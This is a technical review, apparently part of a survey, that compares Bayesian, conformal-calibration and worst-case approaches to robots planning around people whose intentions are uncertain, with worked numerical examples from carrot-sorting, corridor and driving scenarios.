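A robot can also learn what someone wants without asking. If it is unsure about the carrot, it might move slowly towards the vegetable bin and watch for a reaction. Suppose this costs 0.5, and the person objects with probability 0.8 if the bin is wrong and 0.1 if it is right. The robot switches to the orange bin if the person objects and continues otherwise. The expected total cost is 2.6, compared with 4.5 for an immediate guess, so the slow approach is the best option if a question costs 3.

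The survey *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) describes similar behaviour in robots that carry objects with people. The robot can turn the shared object slightly to prompt the person to show where they want to go, and can hold it more loosely while uncertain. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) looks for situations where such evidence is strongest. For every state, the robot computes how much the person's predicted next actions differ between goals. If two goals lie at the end of the same corridor, the predicted steps are the same until the corridor forks, so one observation at the fork is more informative than many before it.

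Control engineers call this the *dual control effect*. Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, define it as a robot's ability to change, with nonzero probability, how uncertain it will be about a hidden state. For a hidden category, such as a driver's preferred lane, the measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the belief. An *explicit* method adds a term to the robot's objective that rewards reducing entropy, and the engineer has to choose the term's weight. Hu and Fisac's *implicit* method approximates the equation for V(b) directly, without such a term, so the robot probes only as far as the information lowers its expected cost. To keep the computation manageable, the planner branches over possible human responses only for the first few steps.

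In simulated driving tests, the robot had to overtake a driver whose lane preference and level of distraction were unknown. The robot probed by approaching along the middle of the road, and the driver's response showed which lane they preferred. In one trial the robot overtook within 6 seconds, while a planner that did not probe was still stuck behind the driver after 10 seconds. In every setting, the implicit planner collided in fewer than 15% of 100 trials, and it traded cost against collisions better than planners that did not probe. The explicit planner also had few collisions, but its cost was consistently higher.

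A collision rate near 15% would be unacceptable on a road. The planner was also slow, needing 0.48 seconds per decision with one other driver and 4 seconds with three other people, while the simulation advanced in 0.2-second steps. The simulated people came from the same kind of game-theoretic model that the planner used to predict them. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of probing when the robot has a nearly correct model of people, the condition the theory assumes.

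Other approximations give up probing to save computation. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes earlier work by Javdani and colleagues on robots that assist a human operator whose goal is hidden. Their method, hindsight optimisation, plans as if the goal will become known after the current step. A robot arm can start to help while the goal is still uncertain, for example by moving towards two cups that stand close together. But because the method assumes the goal will be revealed whatever the robot does, it places no value on actions that would help discover it.

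### What the Bayesian guarantee requires

The Bayesian policy has the lowest expected cumulative cost of any policy with the same observations if four conditions hold. The prior must match how often the robot meets each intent, the model of people must give the correct probability of every observation, the costs must be right, and the planner must solve the problem exactly. The planner then minimises expected cost after every possible history, so no other policy can do better on average over histories.

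Under these conditions, the Bayesian guarantee is stronger than a calibrated one in that it holds for every history the robot might observe, whereas a marginal guarantee averages over histories. If a wrong bin costs 10 and a question costs 1, the robot guesses only when the top intent has a probability of at least 0.9, so after any history that leads it to guess, it has at most a 10% chance of being wrong. The Bayesian guarantee also needs no calibration set.

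If the model is wrong, the theorem does not bound the loss. For example, a robot might assign probability 0.9 to an intent that is correct only 60% of the time. If a wrong guess costs 10 and a question costs 2, the robot expects guessing to cost 1, so it never asks. But guessing actually costs 4 on average, 2 more than asking, and the robot cannot detect this from its own calculation.

Such a belief can easily arise when a robot treats repeated evidence as new. Suppose two intents are equally probable and a camera frame favours one of them by 60 to 40, which makes the odds 1.5. If the next frames show the same scene and the robot counts each as independent, it multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each frame. Its belief reaches 0.88 after five frames and 0.92 after six, although the frames after the first added no new information.

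Calibration would reveal this error. In about 160 of 400 recorded cases with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the true intent would have the lower score. With a 15% limit, the threshold would fall to 0.1, so both intents would stay in the set and the robot would ask every time, at a cost of 2 per case.

### Richer models and inferred confidence

One reply is to model people better. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives every nearby road user a hidden route and a hidden state of attention, since only an attentive driver will try to avoid a collision. Each added variable or road user multiplies the number of possibilities. Five routes and two states of attention give 10 combinations for one road user and 1,000 for three. *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery* (2026) studies robots that intercept a moving target in a crowd. Its planner keeps a belief about each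 person's goal but includes only the nearest few people in its search.

However rich a model is, people can still move in ways to which it gave too little probability, as Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues point out in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*. Fisac and colleagues address this by letting the robot infer how well its model fits. They treat β as a measure of confidence in the model rather than of the person's rationality, and the robot updates a belief over about ten values of β with the same rule it uses for goals. The predictions stay narrow while the person moves as predicted, but deviations shift probability from high values of β to low ones, which spreads the predictions out.

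With the numbers from the carrot example and only two candidates, β = 2 and β = 0, each movement towards a known goal multiplies the odds in favour of β = 2 by 2.4, and each movement elsewhere multiplies them by 0.32. From even odds, five movements towards the goal raise the probability of β = 2 to 99%. Lowering that probability below 50% then takes four movements elsewhere, which could be too slow for a robot about to cross someone's path. Fisac and colleagues therefore move the belief slightly towards a uniform distribution between observations, so that older evidence counts for less.

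They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter that had to fly past. They compared inferred confidence with two fixed values, β = 0.05 and β = 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three performed about equally well. When people stepped around a coffee spill that the robot did not know about, the robot with inferred confidence almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner than the other two, which also came closer to the person. When people walked to a goal missing from the robot's list, all three kept similar distances, but inferred confidence saved several seconds. The walks were recordings, so people could not react to the robot, and the planner also assumes that they don't.

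*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) gives an example of how much earlier a robot can detect danger when it tracks its confidence in its predictions. A simulated robot car approaches a junction at 21 m/s with the right of way, and another car starts to pull out. The predictor expects that car to stay put because the cars around it are standing still. With confidence tracking, the robot detects the danger 47.8 metres before the stop line and could stop there by braking firmly, at 4.6 m/s². Without it, the robot detects the danger only 5.83 metres before the line and crashes, since stopping in time would take about 38 m/s², which no ordinary car can achieve. The example illustrates the mechanism, but it is one constructed scene and can't be used to estimate how often confidence tracking makes such a difference.

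Until recently, such inference was too slow for robots moving quickly among several people. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, by Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), draws many pairs of a goal and a β from the belief and simulates a walk for each pair in parallel on a graphics processor. They report predictions 125 times a second, about 300 times faster than equivalent methods on an ordinary processor, and demonstrated the system on a real robot among several people. To allow this parallel computation, they keep the belief fixed during the simulation, so the predictions ignore what the robot would learn along the way.

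Inferred confidence, β, can only range between purposeful movement toward a listed goal and random movement, so it cannot describe someone who walks briskly to an unlisted goal. After 16 steps, a person who picks directions at random is typically about 4 steps from where they started, while one who walks straight to a goal is 16 steps away. A robot that has inferred low confidence may therefore predict that the person will be too close to their last position. Frequent replanning limits the harm, since the robot then relies mainly on the first few predicted steps.

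The safety figures in these systems also come from the model. Fisac and colleagues reject plans with an estimated collision probability above 1%, and Lu and colleagues add a large penalty once the estimate reaches 10%. Neither threshold comes from counting actual collisions. Fisac and colleagues also replace the probability of a collision anywhere along a path with the highest probability at any single moment, and acknowledge that this is optimistic. If each of 20 moments has a probability of 1%, their estimate is 1%, while the union bound of Lindemann and colleagues would give 20%, and the true probability lies between the two. Fisac and colleagues respond that the robot keeps replanning and can correct an underestimate before it hits anyone. This is plausible at low speeds but is not part of the certificate.

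### Calibration on top of a belief

The two approaches can be combined, because conformal prediction accepts scores from any source. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend using the probabilities of a Bayesian model as the scores. The resulting sets have the promised coverage even if the model is wrong, and under some technical conditions they are the best possible sets with that coverage if the model is right. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (Fong and Holmes, 2021) constructs conformal intervals from samples that a Bayesian analysis has already produced. Its extension to grouped data could suit a robot with several recordings from each of several people.

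*SPARC* (Hossain, Teusch and Müller, 2026) combines a Bayesian model with conformal prediction to forecast human body movement. A neural network predicts where each joint will be, and a Bayesian model of its last layer produces a number κ that grows when the input differs from the training data. The forecast's spread grows with κ. The engineer then divides the forecast errors on 512 recorded windows of movement by the predicted spread, and uses split conformal prediction to find the factor that must multiply every predicted spread to give 95% coverage.

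In all nine combinations of dataset and test protocol, SPARC assigned a higher probability to the movements that followed than any of 17 other methods did. Its calibrated regions also ranked narrowest on average. On the main dataset, the tenth of windows with the highest κ had errors 1.79 times the average, so a robot could slow down when κ is high. However, the 95% applies to one coordinate of one joint at one moment, averaged over situations, and not to the whole body. Hossain and colleagues tested only the forecasts, so we don't yet know how much a planner would gain from them.

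Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, derive the conformal methods themselves from Bayesian reasoning. Their belief is about the robot's true risk, given the losses in the calibration set. They bound this risk by a weighted average of the n observed losses and the maximum loss B. The n + 1 weights are random and add up to one, and every such set of weights is equally likely. Conformal risk control keeps the mean of this weighted average below the limit, but an engineer can also require 95% or 99% of the average's distribution to lie below it.

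In a simulation with ten calibration cases, conformal risk control chose a setting over the risk limit in 20.9% of trials, compared with 0.1% for the Bayesian rule at 95%. On a collection of labelled photographs, conformal risk control exceeded the limit in 43.8% of trials and the Bayesian rule in 5.1%, although the Bayesian rule's prediction sets were only slightly larger, averaging 3.04 labels rather than 2.93. The upper-bound method of Bates and colleagues, using Hoeffding's inequality, never exceeded the limit, but its sets averaged 3.57 labels.

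For a yes-or-no loss, the Bayesian rule's condition is algebraically identical to that of *Learn then Test* with an exact binomial p-value. With 400 episodes, a 15% limit and 99% confidence, both allow 43 failures. The interpretation differs because the Bayesian statement is about the calibration set that the engineer actually has. Snell and Griffiths still assume independent draws from one distribution and a bounded loss. They also take the worst case over all priors, so their rule uses no knowledge about people and can't determine what the robot should do with the carrot.

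An engineer who wants both kinds of reasoning could calibrate the planner's decisions directly. The robot would still minimise expected cost under its belief, but with the cost of every error multiplied by a factor w, which the engineer would choose from recorded episodes using *Learn then Test*. In the example where intents given a probability of 0.9 are correct only 60% of the time, the planner guesses at w = 1, because the expected cost of guessing is 1 and a question costs 2. At w = 4 the weighted cost of guessing is 4, so the planner asks. If the limit on the average cost is 3, the test would almost certainly certify w = 4 but not w = 1, even though the belief is still wrong. The engineer would need episodes run at each value of w. A single factor would also make the robot ask more often in situations where its belief was accurate.

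## The robust position: plan for the worst intent in a set

Multiplying the penalty for errors makes a Bayesian robot more careful, but the robot will still take any risk it considers improbable enough. In robust planning, the engineer specifies a set of things the person might do, and the robot accepts only plans that are safe for everything in the set, however improbable.

Planning for the worst intent in a set is most attractive where a collision can injure someone, because recorded trials can rarely show that an injury is improbable enough. If a robot completes n episodes without a collision, an engineer can conclude with 99% confidence only that the collision rate is below about 4.6/n. Certifying a rate of one in a million would take about 4.6 million collision-free episodes. A limit on how fast people walk is easier to check and does not depend on what they want. The guarantee also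 holds for each person in each episode, not just on average. It covers someone who stumbles or deliberately tests the robot, provided their movements stay within the set.

### The worst case and the average

Let L(a, θ) be the loss from action a when the person's intent is θ, and let Θ be the set of intents. A robust planner solves

min over a of max over θ in Θ of L(a, θ),

while a Bayesian planner with belief b solves

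min over a of Σ b(θ)·L(a, θ).

If putting the carrot in the wrong bin has a loss of 10 and asking a question has a loss of 2, every bin has a worst-case loss of 10, so the robust robot asks. The Bayesian robot stopped asking once the person's hand moved towards the orange bin, but the robust robot ignores that movement. It would ask even if the orange bin had a probability of 99.9%, as long as another bin remained in the set.

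Ignoring probabilities can also leave a robot with no basis for a choice. In the version where the vegetable bin feeds a soup, a wrongly placed carrot carries a penalty of 20 there and 5 in either of the other bins. If the robot can't ask, the orange bin and the toy bin both have a worst case of 5, so the min-max rule ranks them equally, although the toy bin has a score of only 0.08.

The rule makes more sense in a narrow corridor. Suppose a robot with a heavy cart meets a person coming the other way. If the robot tries to pass and the person keeps to their side, the loss is zero, but if the person steps across, the robot hits them and the loss is 1,000. Waiting in a doorway has a loss of 10 either way. If people step across in 0.5% of such encounters, passing has an expected loss of 5, so the Bayesian robot passes. The robust robot waits because it compares worst-case losses, which are 1,000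 for passing and 10 for waiting.

A Bayesian can reply that 1,000 is too low a cost for an injury, and that the Bayesian robot would also wait if the cost were above 2,000. But this reply still relies on the 0.5% figure. If the true figure is 3%, passing has an average cost of 30 even when an injury is set at 1,000. The robust robot waits because stepping across is possible, whatever its probability.

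### Reachability and robust control

Waiting in a doorway works only if the robot decides to wait early enough. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the latest moment at which it can decide. It treats the encounter as a game in which the robot tries to avoid a collision and the person tries to cause one, each within physical limits.

Let x be the joint state of robot and person, and let g(x) be the gap between them, which is zero or negative in a collision. Let V(x, t) be the smallest gap that will occur between time t and the end of the game, T, if both sides play as well as they can and the person can respond to each of the robot's moves. From any state with V ≤ 0, the person can force a collision. The function V solves

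min{ ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∇V·f(x, u, d), g(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = g(x),

where f gives the rate at which the state changes under the robot's control u and the person's movement d. In words, V is the smaller of the present gap and the best value that the robot can secure from the next instant onwards. A computer solves this backward from T on a grid of states.

Suppose a robot drives at speed v towards a person who may walk towards it at speed w, and the robot can brake at a rate a. If only contact with a moving robot counts as a collision, the robot must start to brake at a gap of at least v²/(2a) + wv/a. With v = 1 m/s, w = 1.6 m/s and a = 2 m/s², the gap is 0.25 + 0.80 = 1.05 m, of which 0.80 m is due to the person's walking. If contact with a stationary robot also counts, the robot has to back away at the person's speed. It then needs a gap of (v + w)²/(2a), or 1.69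 m, and a clear path behind it. If it can't reverse, no gap is large enough to prevent contact with a person who keeps walking towards it.

Once V is known, the robot can follow its ordinary planner wherever V is well above zero, and a safety filter needs to intervene only near the boundary. But the grid used to compute V grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. With 100 points per dimension, a four-dimensional state needs 100 million points and a six-dimensional one needs a trillion, so exact solutions are practical only for small problems.

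*Robust model predictive control* avoids the grid by planning only from the robot's current state. At each step, the planner searches for a sequence of moves that satisfies every constraint for every movement in the set. A person who walks at up to 1.6 m/s could be anywhere within 1.6 m after one second and within 4.8 m after three, so a long plan soon has no free space left. A short horizon is enough if every plan ends in a state that counts as safe indefinitely, such as a standstill. If the planner finds no such sequence at the next step, the robot follows the rest of its previous plan. The shield that Thumm and colleagues used for their robot arm works this way.

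### Speed and separation in ISO 10218

Industrial safety rules apply similar reasoning. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates the requirements for shared workspaces that ISO issued in 2016 as a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. Under *speed and separation monitoring*, a robot may move only while its distance from the nearest person exceeds a protective distance. That distance is the sum of how far the person could walk while the robot reacts and brakes, how far the robot travels in that time, and allowances for measurement error and for a hand that enters the monitored area before the sensor detects it. If the system does not measure the person's speed, the specification requires it to assume that the person is walking straight towards the robot at 1.6 m/s.

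For the robot above, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a braking time of 0.5 seconds, the person could walk 0.96 m and the robot would travel 0.35 m. The protective distance is therefore 1.31 m plus the allowances, whatever the person intends.

However, 1.6 m/s is only a brisk walk. Someone running at 3 m/s would need a protective distance of 2.15 m, so the rule covers a conventional worst case, not every movement a person could make. In another mode, the standard allows contact but limits the robot's force and pressure on the body. The standard also assumes a worst case only for the person's movement. For the equipment it uses a probability, limiting dangerous failures of the safety function to 10⁻⁶ per hour.

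### One first move and a branch for each intent

A planner that minimises its worst-case *cost* can be needlessly cautious even when all its options are safe. The vehicle in the earlier example could brake at once, at a cost of 5, or hold its speed, at a cost of 1, until it was clear whether the pedestrian would cross. Since it might still have to brake after waiting, holding speed has a worst-case cost of 6, so a min-max planner brakes at once. If both plans are safe, it seems better to hold speed, which has the lower expected cost.

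Contingency planning makes this possible by requiring safety for every intent while minimising expected cost. Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023), in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, compute one trajectory z_θ for each intent θ and solve

minimise Σ b(θ)·J(z_θ), subject to h_θ(z_θ) ≥ 0 for every θ,

where J is the robot's cost and h_θ collects the safety constraints under intent θ. All trajectories must use the same controls until a *branching time*, when the planner expects to know the intent. The robot therefore has a single first move that leaves a safe continuation for each intent. The problem is a game because each predicted person also chooses a best response to the robot's trajectory.

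In the main example, a car approaches a pedestrian in the middle of the road who may go left or right. If the plan branches immediately, the car has to commit to the more probable intent and may be on a collision course with the pedestrian. If the plan never branches, one path must suit both intents, so both sides of the road are blocked and the car brakes hard. With a branching time in between, the car slows slightly and can still pass the pedestrian on either side.

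Peters and colleagues simulated this scene and a highway overtaking manoeuvre from 70 starting positions each, with five levels of randomness in how people moved. Planners that assumed a single future failed significantly more often than the others. The contingency planner and the planner that never branches both failed in fewer than 1% of runs at every level, and the contingency planner did better on the robot's objective function. Its advantage depended on estimating the branching time during the drive. When the branching time was always set to one step ahead, as if the intent would be clear by then, much of the benefit disappeared.

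The simulated people followed the same game-theoretic model that the planner used, so the failure rates are weak evidence about real pedestrians. The guarantee is also narrower than in reachability, because it covers only the predicted trajectory for each listed intent and not every movement a person could make. The branches are safe only if the robot knows the intent when it reaches the fork. The planner places the fork where it predicts that its belief will have an entropy of at most 0.25, which for two intents means at least about 96% confidence in one of them. The car might have a safe path on the left for one intent and on the right for the other, but be too close to stop if the person is still undecided.

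Each additional person also multiplies the number of branches. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) adds a second pedestrian with the same two possible intents, which gives four combinations. The second pedestrian starts to move later, so the robot learns each pedestrian's intent at a different time and can split its plan in stages.

### Between the average and the worst case

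Several criteria lie between expected loss and the worst case. *Value at risk* at level ε is the loss that the robot exceeds with probability at most ε. It ignores how bad the remaining outcomes are. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst share ε of outcomes, and one can compute it as

CVaR = min over c of { c + E[max(L − c, 0)]/ε }.

At ε = 100%, CVaR equals the ordinary expected loss, and as ε approaches zero it approaches the worst-case loss. In the corridor, the worst 5% of outcomes from passing include every collision, and collisions make up a tenth of that 5%, so the CVaR is 100 and the robot waits. It would pass only if ε were above 50%. But the calculation still uses the 0.5% collision probability, so CVaR makes the robot more averse to large losses without protecting it from a wrong model.

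*Distributionally robust* planning allows for error in the model's probabilities. The engineer specifies a set of probability distributions, called an ambiguity set, and the robot minimises its highest expected loss over the set. A set with one distribution gives the Bayesian plan, and a set with every distribution over Θ gives the min-max plan. Suppose the figure of 0.5% comes from 400 recorded encounters in which 2 people stepped across. With 99% confidence, the true probability is at most about 2.1%, so the expected loss from passing could be as high as 21, and the robot waits. If the engineer records 2,200 encounters and 11 people step across, the upper limit falls to just under 1%, and the robot passes.

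| Criterion | Loss from passing | Loss from waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 5 | 10 | Pass |
| Value at risk, 5% | 0 | 10 | Pass |
| CVaR, 5% | 100 | 10 | Wait |
| Highest expected loss, probability up to 2.1% | 21 | 10 | Wait |
| Worst case | 1,000 | 10 | Wait |

A single probability is easy to bound, but what a person does usually depends on the situation. In *Safe Interactive Motion Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Optimal Control*, Börve, Murgovski and colleagues study a driver who may stop or go at an intersection. They train a model to predict this choice from the positions and speeds of both vehicles. The ambiguity set contains every distribution within η of the model's prediction, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. The true distribution lies in the set with probability at least (1 − r/η)(1 − α), where r is a bound on the model's average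 excess error that holds with probability 1 − α.

They present this as unfinished work, with a simulation study still to come, and the bound they give as an example is very loose. Even if the inputs and the model's parameters have a norm of at most 1, the bound gives r = 0.69 for 400 samples and α = 1%. For 90% confidence, the engineer must then set η to about 7.6, which is large enough to include every distribution, so the method becomes plain worst-case planning. With 2.3 million samples, η could be 0.1, but a predicted probability of 50% would still stand for anything from 28% to 72%. The method can use other bounds, and it will need a much tighter one.

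### Scenario optimisation and its link to conformal bounds

*Scenario optimisation* replaces "safe for everything in the set" with "safe in every recorded case". The engineer collects m independent cases, such as recorded walks, and chooses the cheapest plan that satisfies the constraint from each of them. The engineer may also discard r awkward cases to get a cheaper plan. If the plan has d adjustable numbers and the problem is convex, theory limits the probability V that the plan violates the constraint in a new case. For problems in which exactly d cases determine the solution, O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, state the two main bounds as

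E[V] ≤ (r + d)/(m + 1) and P(V ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − P(Bin(m, ε) ≤ r + d − 1).

These bounds resemble the conformal bounds because both rely on exchangeability. If we add the new case to the other m and solve the problem again with all m + 1, the new case can have violated the original plan only if it is now one of the r discarded cases or one of the d that determine the solution. It is equally likely to be any of the m + 1 cases, so the probability that it violates the original plan is at most (r + d)/(m + 1).

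O'Sullivan and colleagues show that split conformal prediction is the special case with one adjustable number, the cut-off. If an engineer chooses the smallest margin that covers all but 59 of 400 recorded prediction errors, that margin is the 341st smallest error. The scenario bound on its miss rate is 60/401, or 14.96%, the same as in the conformal calculation. To be 99% confident that the miss rate is at most 15%, the engineer can leave up to 43 errors uncovered, the same number of failures that *Learn then Test* allows with an exact binomial p-value.

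The methods differ when the plan has many adjustable numbers. With a path described by ten numbers, scenario optimisation lets the engineer discard only 50 cases to keep the average violation rate under 15%, or 30 to have 99% confidence, since the theorem requires discarding in batches of ten. Conformal calibration loses only one case however complicated the plan is, because it tunes a single margin on data not used in the rest of the design. Scenario optimisation may find a better plan because it can use all the data to shape it, but the more numbers it tunes, the fewer cases the engineer may discard.

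The convexity requirement is also a problem for robots, because passing a person on the left and passing on the right can both be safe while the average of the two paths goes through the person. Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, proves that the bound on average risk holds without convexity if a small group of retained cases determines the plan, so that removing any other retained case leaves the plan unchanged. In a non-convex problem, however, the engineer may not know in advance how large that group can be. The result also does not extend to the stronger bound with 99% confidence.

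### Sets that are too wide or too narrow

A robust guarantee holds only for the behaviours in the set. Adding more behaviours makes the guarantee more credible but the robot less useful. If the robust robot in the corridor must allow for any movement at up to 1.6 m/s, a person 3 m away could be anywhere across a corridor 2 m wide within about a second and a half, and the robot may never find a plan that passes them. If the engineer assumes instead that people keep to their side, the robot passes freely, but the guarantee does not cover the 0.5% of people who do not keep to theirs.

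One reply is to shrink the set as intent becomes clear, for example by dropping every intent with a probability below 5%. In the carrot example, the hand's first movement towards the orange bin rules out the toy bin, but two bins remain and the robot still asks. After a second such movement, the probability of the vegetable bin falls to 3%, and the robot can act. But this rule brings back the probability model that robust planning was meant to avoid. If the model is wrong and the robot drops the true intent, planning for the worst case over the remaining intents offers no protection.

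The other reply is to calibrate the set on data, as Thumm and colleagues did for their robot arm. The robot then plans for the worst case within the set, and calibration bounds how often the truth lies outside it. This replaces certainty with a stated error rate. An engineer who relies on a speed limit of 1.6 m/s also accepts some errors, without stating how many.

### When the worst case over a prediction set is optimal

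Planning for the worst case within a calibrated set might seem to combine the caution of one approach with the errors of the other. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, prove that it is the best policy for a particular kind of decision maker. This agent sees a situation X, chooses an action a(X), and receives a utility u(a(X), Y) that depends on an unknown outcome Y, such as the person's intent. It wants to state a guaranteed utility ν(X) in each situation and be wrong at most a share α of the time. Formally, it maximises the average of ν(X) subject to

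P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

This is a version of value at risk that averages over situations. Kiyani and colleagues first suppose that the agent knows only that a prediction set contains Y with probability at least 1 − α. If α is below 0.5, the agent's best policy against every distribution consistent with that coverage is to choose the action with the highest worst-case utility over the set.

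Their second result is more surprising. An agent with full knowledge of the probabilities gains nothing by using them for anything other than choosing a set and planning for its worst case. Take the best possible policy a(X) with its guarantee ν(X), and form the set of all outcomes for which a(X) yields at least ν(X). By the constraint above, this set contains the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α. The worst case of a(X) over the set is at least ν(X), so a max-min rule does at least as well as the original policy. Conversely, whenever a set contains the true outcome, the max-min action yields at least its worst-case utility over that set, so the max-min rule satisfies the constraint.

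However, the set has to suit the decision. In the earlier example, window spray from the closet scored 0.40, and soup and crackers from the kitchen scored 0.30 each. Suppose these scores are true probabilities and the robot accepts a 40% error rate. A set built from the highest score down includes the spray and at least one kitchen item, so the robot can't settle on a room. The set of soup and crackers also has 60% coverage, and it sends the robot to the kitchen. The thresholds in KnowNo and ordinary split conformal prediction can't produce this set. Kiyani and colleagues derive the optimal sets for known probabilities, assuming that X has a continuous distribution. For estimated probabilities, they give an algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, whose coverage holds for any predictor if the data are exchangeable. How close its decisions come to the optimum depends on the predictor.

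*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* tests Risk-Averse Calibration on chest X-rays with four possible conditions and four possible actions. A policy that maximised expected utility took no action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. Risk-Averse Calibration with α = 2% reduced that share to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%.

The table of utilities explains much of the difference. Taking no action has a utility of 10 if the patient is healthy and 0 if the patient has COVID-19, while further testing has utilities of 4 and 8 respectively. If these are the only two possibilities, maximising expected utility means taking no action whenever the patient is healthy with a probability above 57%. A max-min rule that keeps both conditions in the set chooses testing because its worst-case utility is 4, compared with 0 for no action. A Bayesian could object that if missing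 a case of COVID-19 is so serious, its utility should be lower than 0. At −50, maximising expected utility would mean testing unless the patient was healthy with a probability of at least 91%.

Value at risk has the opposite weakness in the corridor. With α = 5%, the set can leave out people who step across. Passing then has a worst case of 0 within the set, so the risk-averse robot passes and hits one person in 200. It would do the same if the collision cost a million. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, therefore derive the best rule for an agent that minimises expected loss but knows only the prediction set. In the worst distribution consistent with coverage, the worst outcome inside the set has probability 1 − α and the worst outcome outside it has probability α. The robot should minimise

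L_in + α·max(L_out − L_in, 0),

where L_in and L_out are the action's largest losses inside and outside the set. Passing now scores 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 against 10 for waiting, so the robot waits. Wang and Dobriban prove this for coverage that holds in every situation, but in practice they apply the rule to sets with only marginal coverage.

Marginal coverage can also hold when one action is much more dangerous than the others. If a robot waits in 90% of encounters and passes in 10%, a 5% limit on failures across all encounters allows half of the passes to go wrong. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a separate threshold for each action, so that the limit applies to passing and waiting separately. The method requires a finite list of actions, and it can be conservative because changing the prediction sets also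 changes which encounters lead to each action.

All these results assume that the outcome is fixed before the robot acts. This is true of a disease, and of the bin a person has in mind for a carrot, but a pedestrian may stop or step aside because the robot has started to pass. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) addresses decisions that change the outcome, and requires the sets to cover the outcome that occurs under the policy derived from them.

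## Does the guarantee hold when people react to the robot or differ from the sample?

A calibrated bound applies to people who behave as they did in the recordings. But those people were responding to a particular robot, and calibration changes how that robot acts. If people respond differently to the new behaviour, the recordings no longer represent them. A difference between the episodes in calibration and those in use is a *distribution shift*, which is *policy-induced* if the robot's own policy causes it. The three positions first differ here, because each makes a different assumption about how people will react.

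Suppose a delivery robot crosses the path of pedestrians, who either stop for it or walk on. An engineer records 400 encounters with the robot driving cautiously at 0.5 m/s. People see it early enough to stop, and only 20 of the 400 (5%) walk on. A 15% limit allows up to 59 misses, so the prediction set can contain "will stop" alone. Given that prediction, the robot speeds up to 1.5 m/s. People now notice it later, when many have already started to cross, and 40% walk on. The prediction set therefore misses more often than the 15% limit allows, even though the engineer calculated it correctly.

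Recalibrating on data collected at the new speed would make the robot alternate between two speeds. At 1.5 m/s, about 160 of 400 people would walk on, so the recalibrated set would contain both possibilities and the robot would slow down to 0.5 m/s. People would then stop for it again, and after the next calibration it would return to 1.5 m/s. A robot that can also drive at speeds in between might avoid this cycle. If the share of people who walk on rises evenly from 5% to 40% between the two speeds, it reaches 15% at about 0.79 m/s. At that speed the set "will stop" is just valid, so the robot would not need to change its behaviour.

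An engineer who calibrates in an office and deploys in a care home also faces a shift, but the robot did not cause it, and new recordings from the care home would fix it. Habits can also change over time, for example when regular visitors learn that the robot always stops and no longer wait for it. Guo and colleagues point out that prediction errors in crowds change as the crowd and its surroundings change. New recordings help with such drift until they go out of date. Online adjustment can track the drift without new recordings, but it limits only an average over time. With a policy-induced shift, each new calibration changes the policy again, so the engineer has to know something about how people react. RCIP's condition that all past actions were correct rules out reactions to the robot's mistakes, but not reactions to how boldly it moves.

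### Weighting the calibration data

If the engineer knows how much more often each kind of episode will occur in use than in calibration, weights can correct for the difference. Tibshirani and colleagues introduced this version of conformal prediction in 2019. Each calibration case gets a weight equal to its *likelihood ratio*, the probability of such a case in use divided by its probability in calibration. The cut-off q is the smallest value for which

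(weight of calibration cases with scores above q) + w* ≤ α·(weight of all calibration cases + w*),

where w* is the weight of the new case. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

Suppose 300 of the 400 people in the recordings were younger adults and 100 were older, but 80% of the people in the care home are older. Each younger person then has a weight of 0.20/0.75 = 0.27, and each older person 0.80/0.25 = 3.2. An ordinary cut-off that misses 24 younger people and 35 older ones meets the 15% limit in the recordings but would miss about 30% of the time in the care home. When the robot meets an older person, the weighted rule allows misses with a total weight of about 57, such as 20 younger people and 16 older ones.

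Weighting makes the data less informative. It reduces the effective sample size from 400 to about 153, by a common measure that divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of their squares. The method also assumes that older people in the care home behave like older people in the recordings, which cannot be checked using the weights.

When the policy changes, the engineer can compute the ratio from the action probabilities of the old and new policies, as Prinster and colleagues do in their reweighting. But if the cautious robot drove at 1.5 m/s in only 20 of its 400 encounters and the new one always drives at that speed, the other 380 encounters get zero weight. The engineer is then in effect calibrating on 20 cases.

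### Widening the set

An engineer who doesn't know the ratio may still assume that the two distributions are close. One measure of closeness is *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the distance is at most 5 percentage points, a set with 90% coverage in calibration has at least 85% coverage in use. For a 15% limit and 400 cases, the cut-off therefore moves from the 341st smallest score to the 361st. In the pedestrian example, however, the share of people who walk on changes by 35 points, which exceeds the 15% limit, so the engineer has to include both possibilities.

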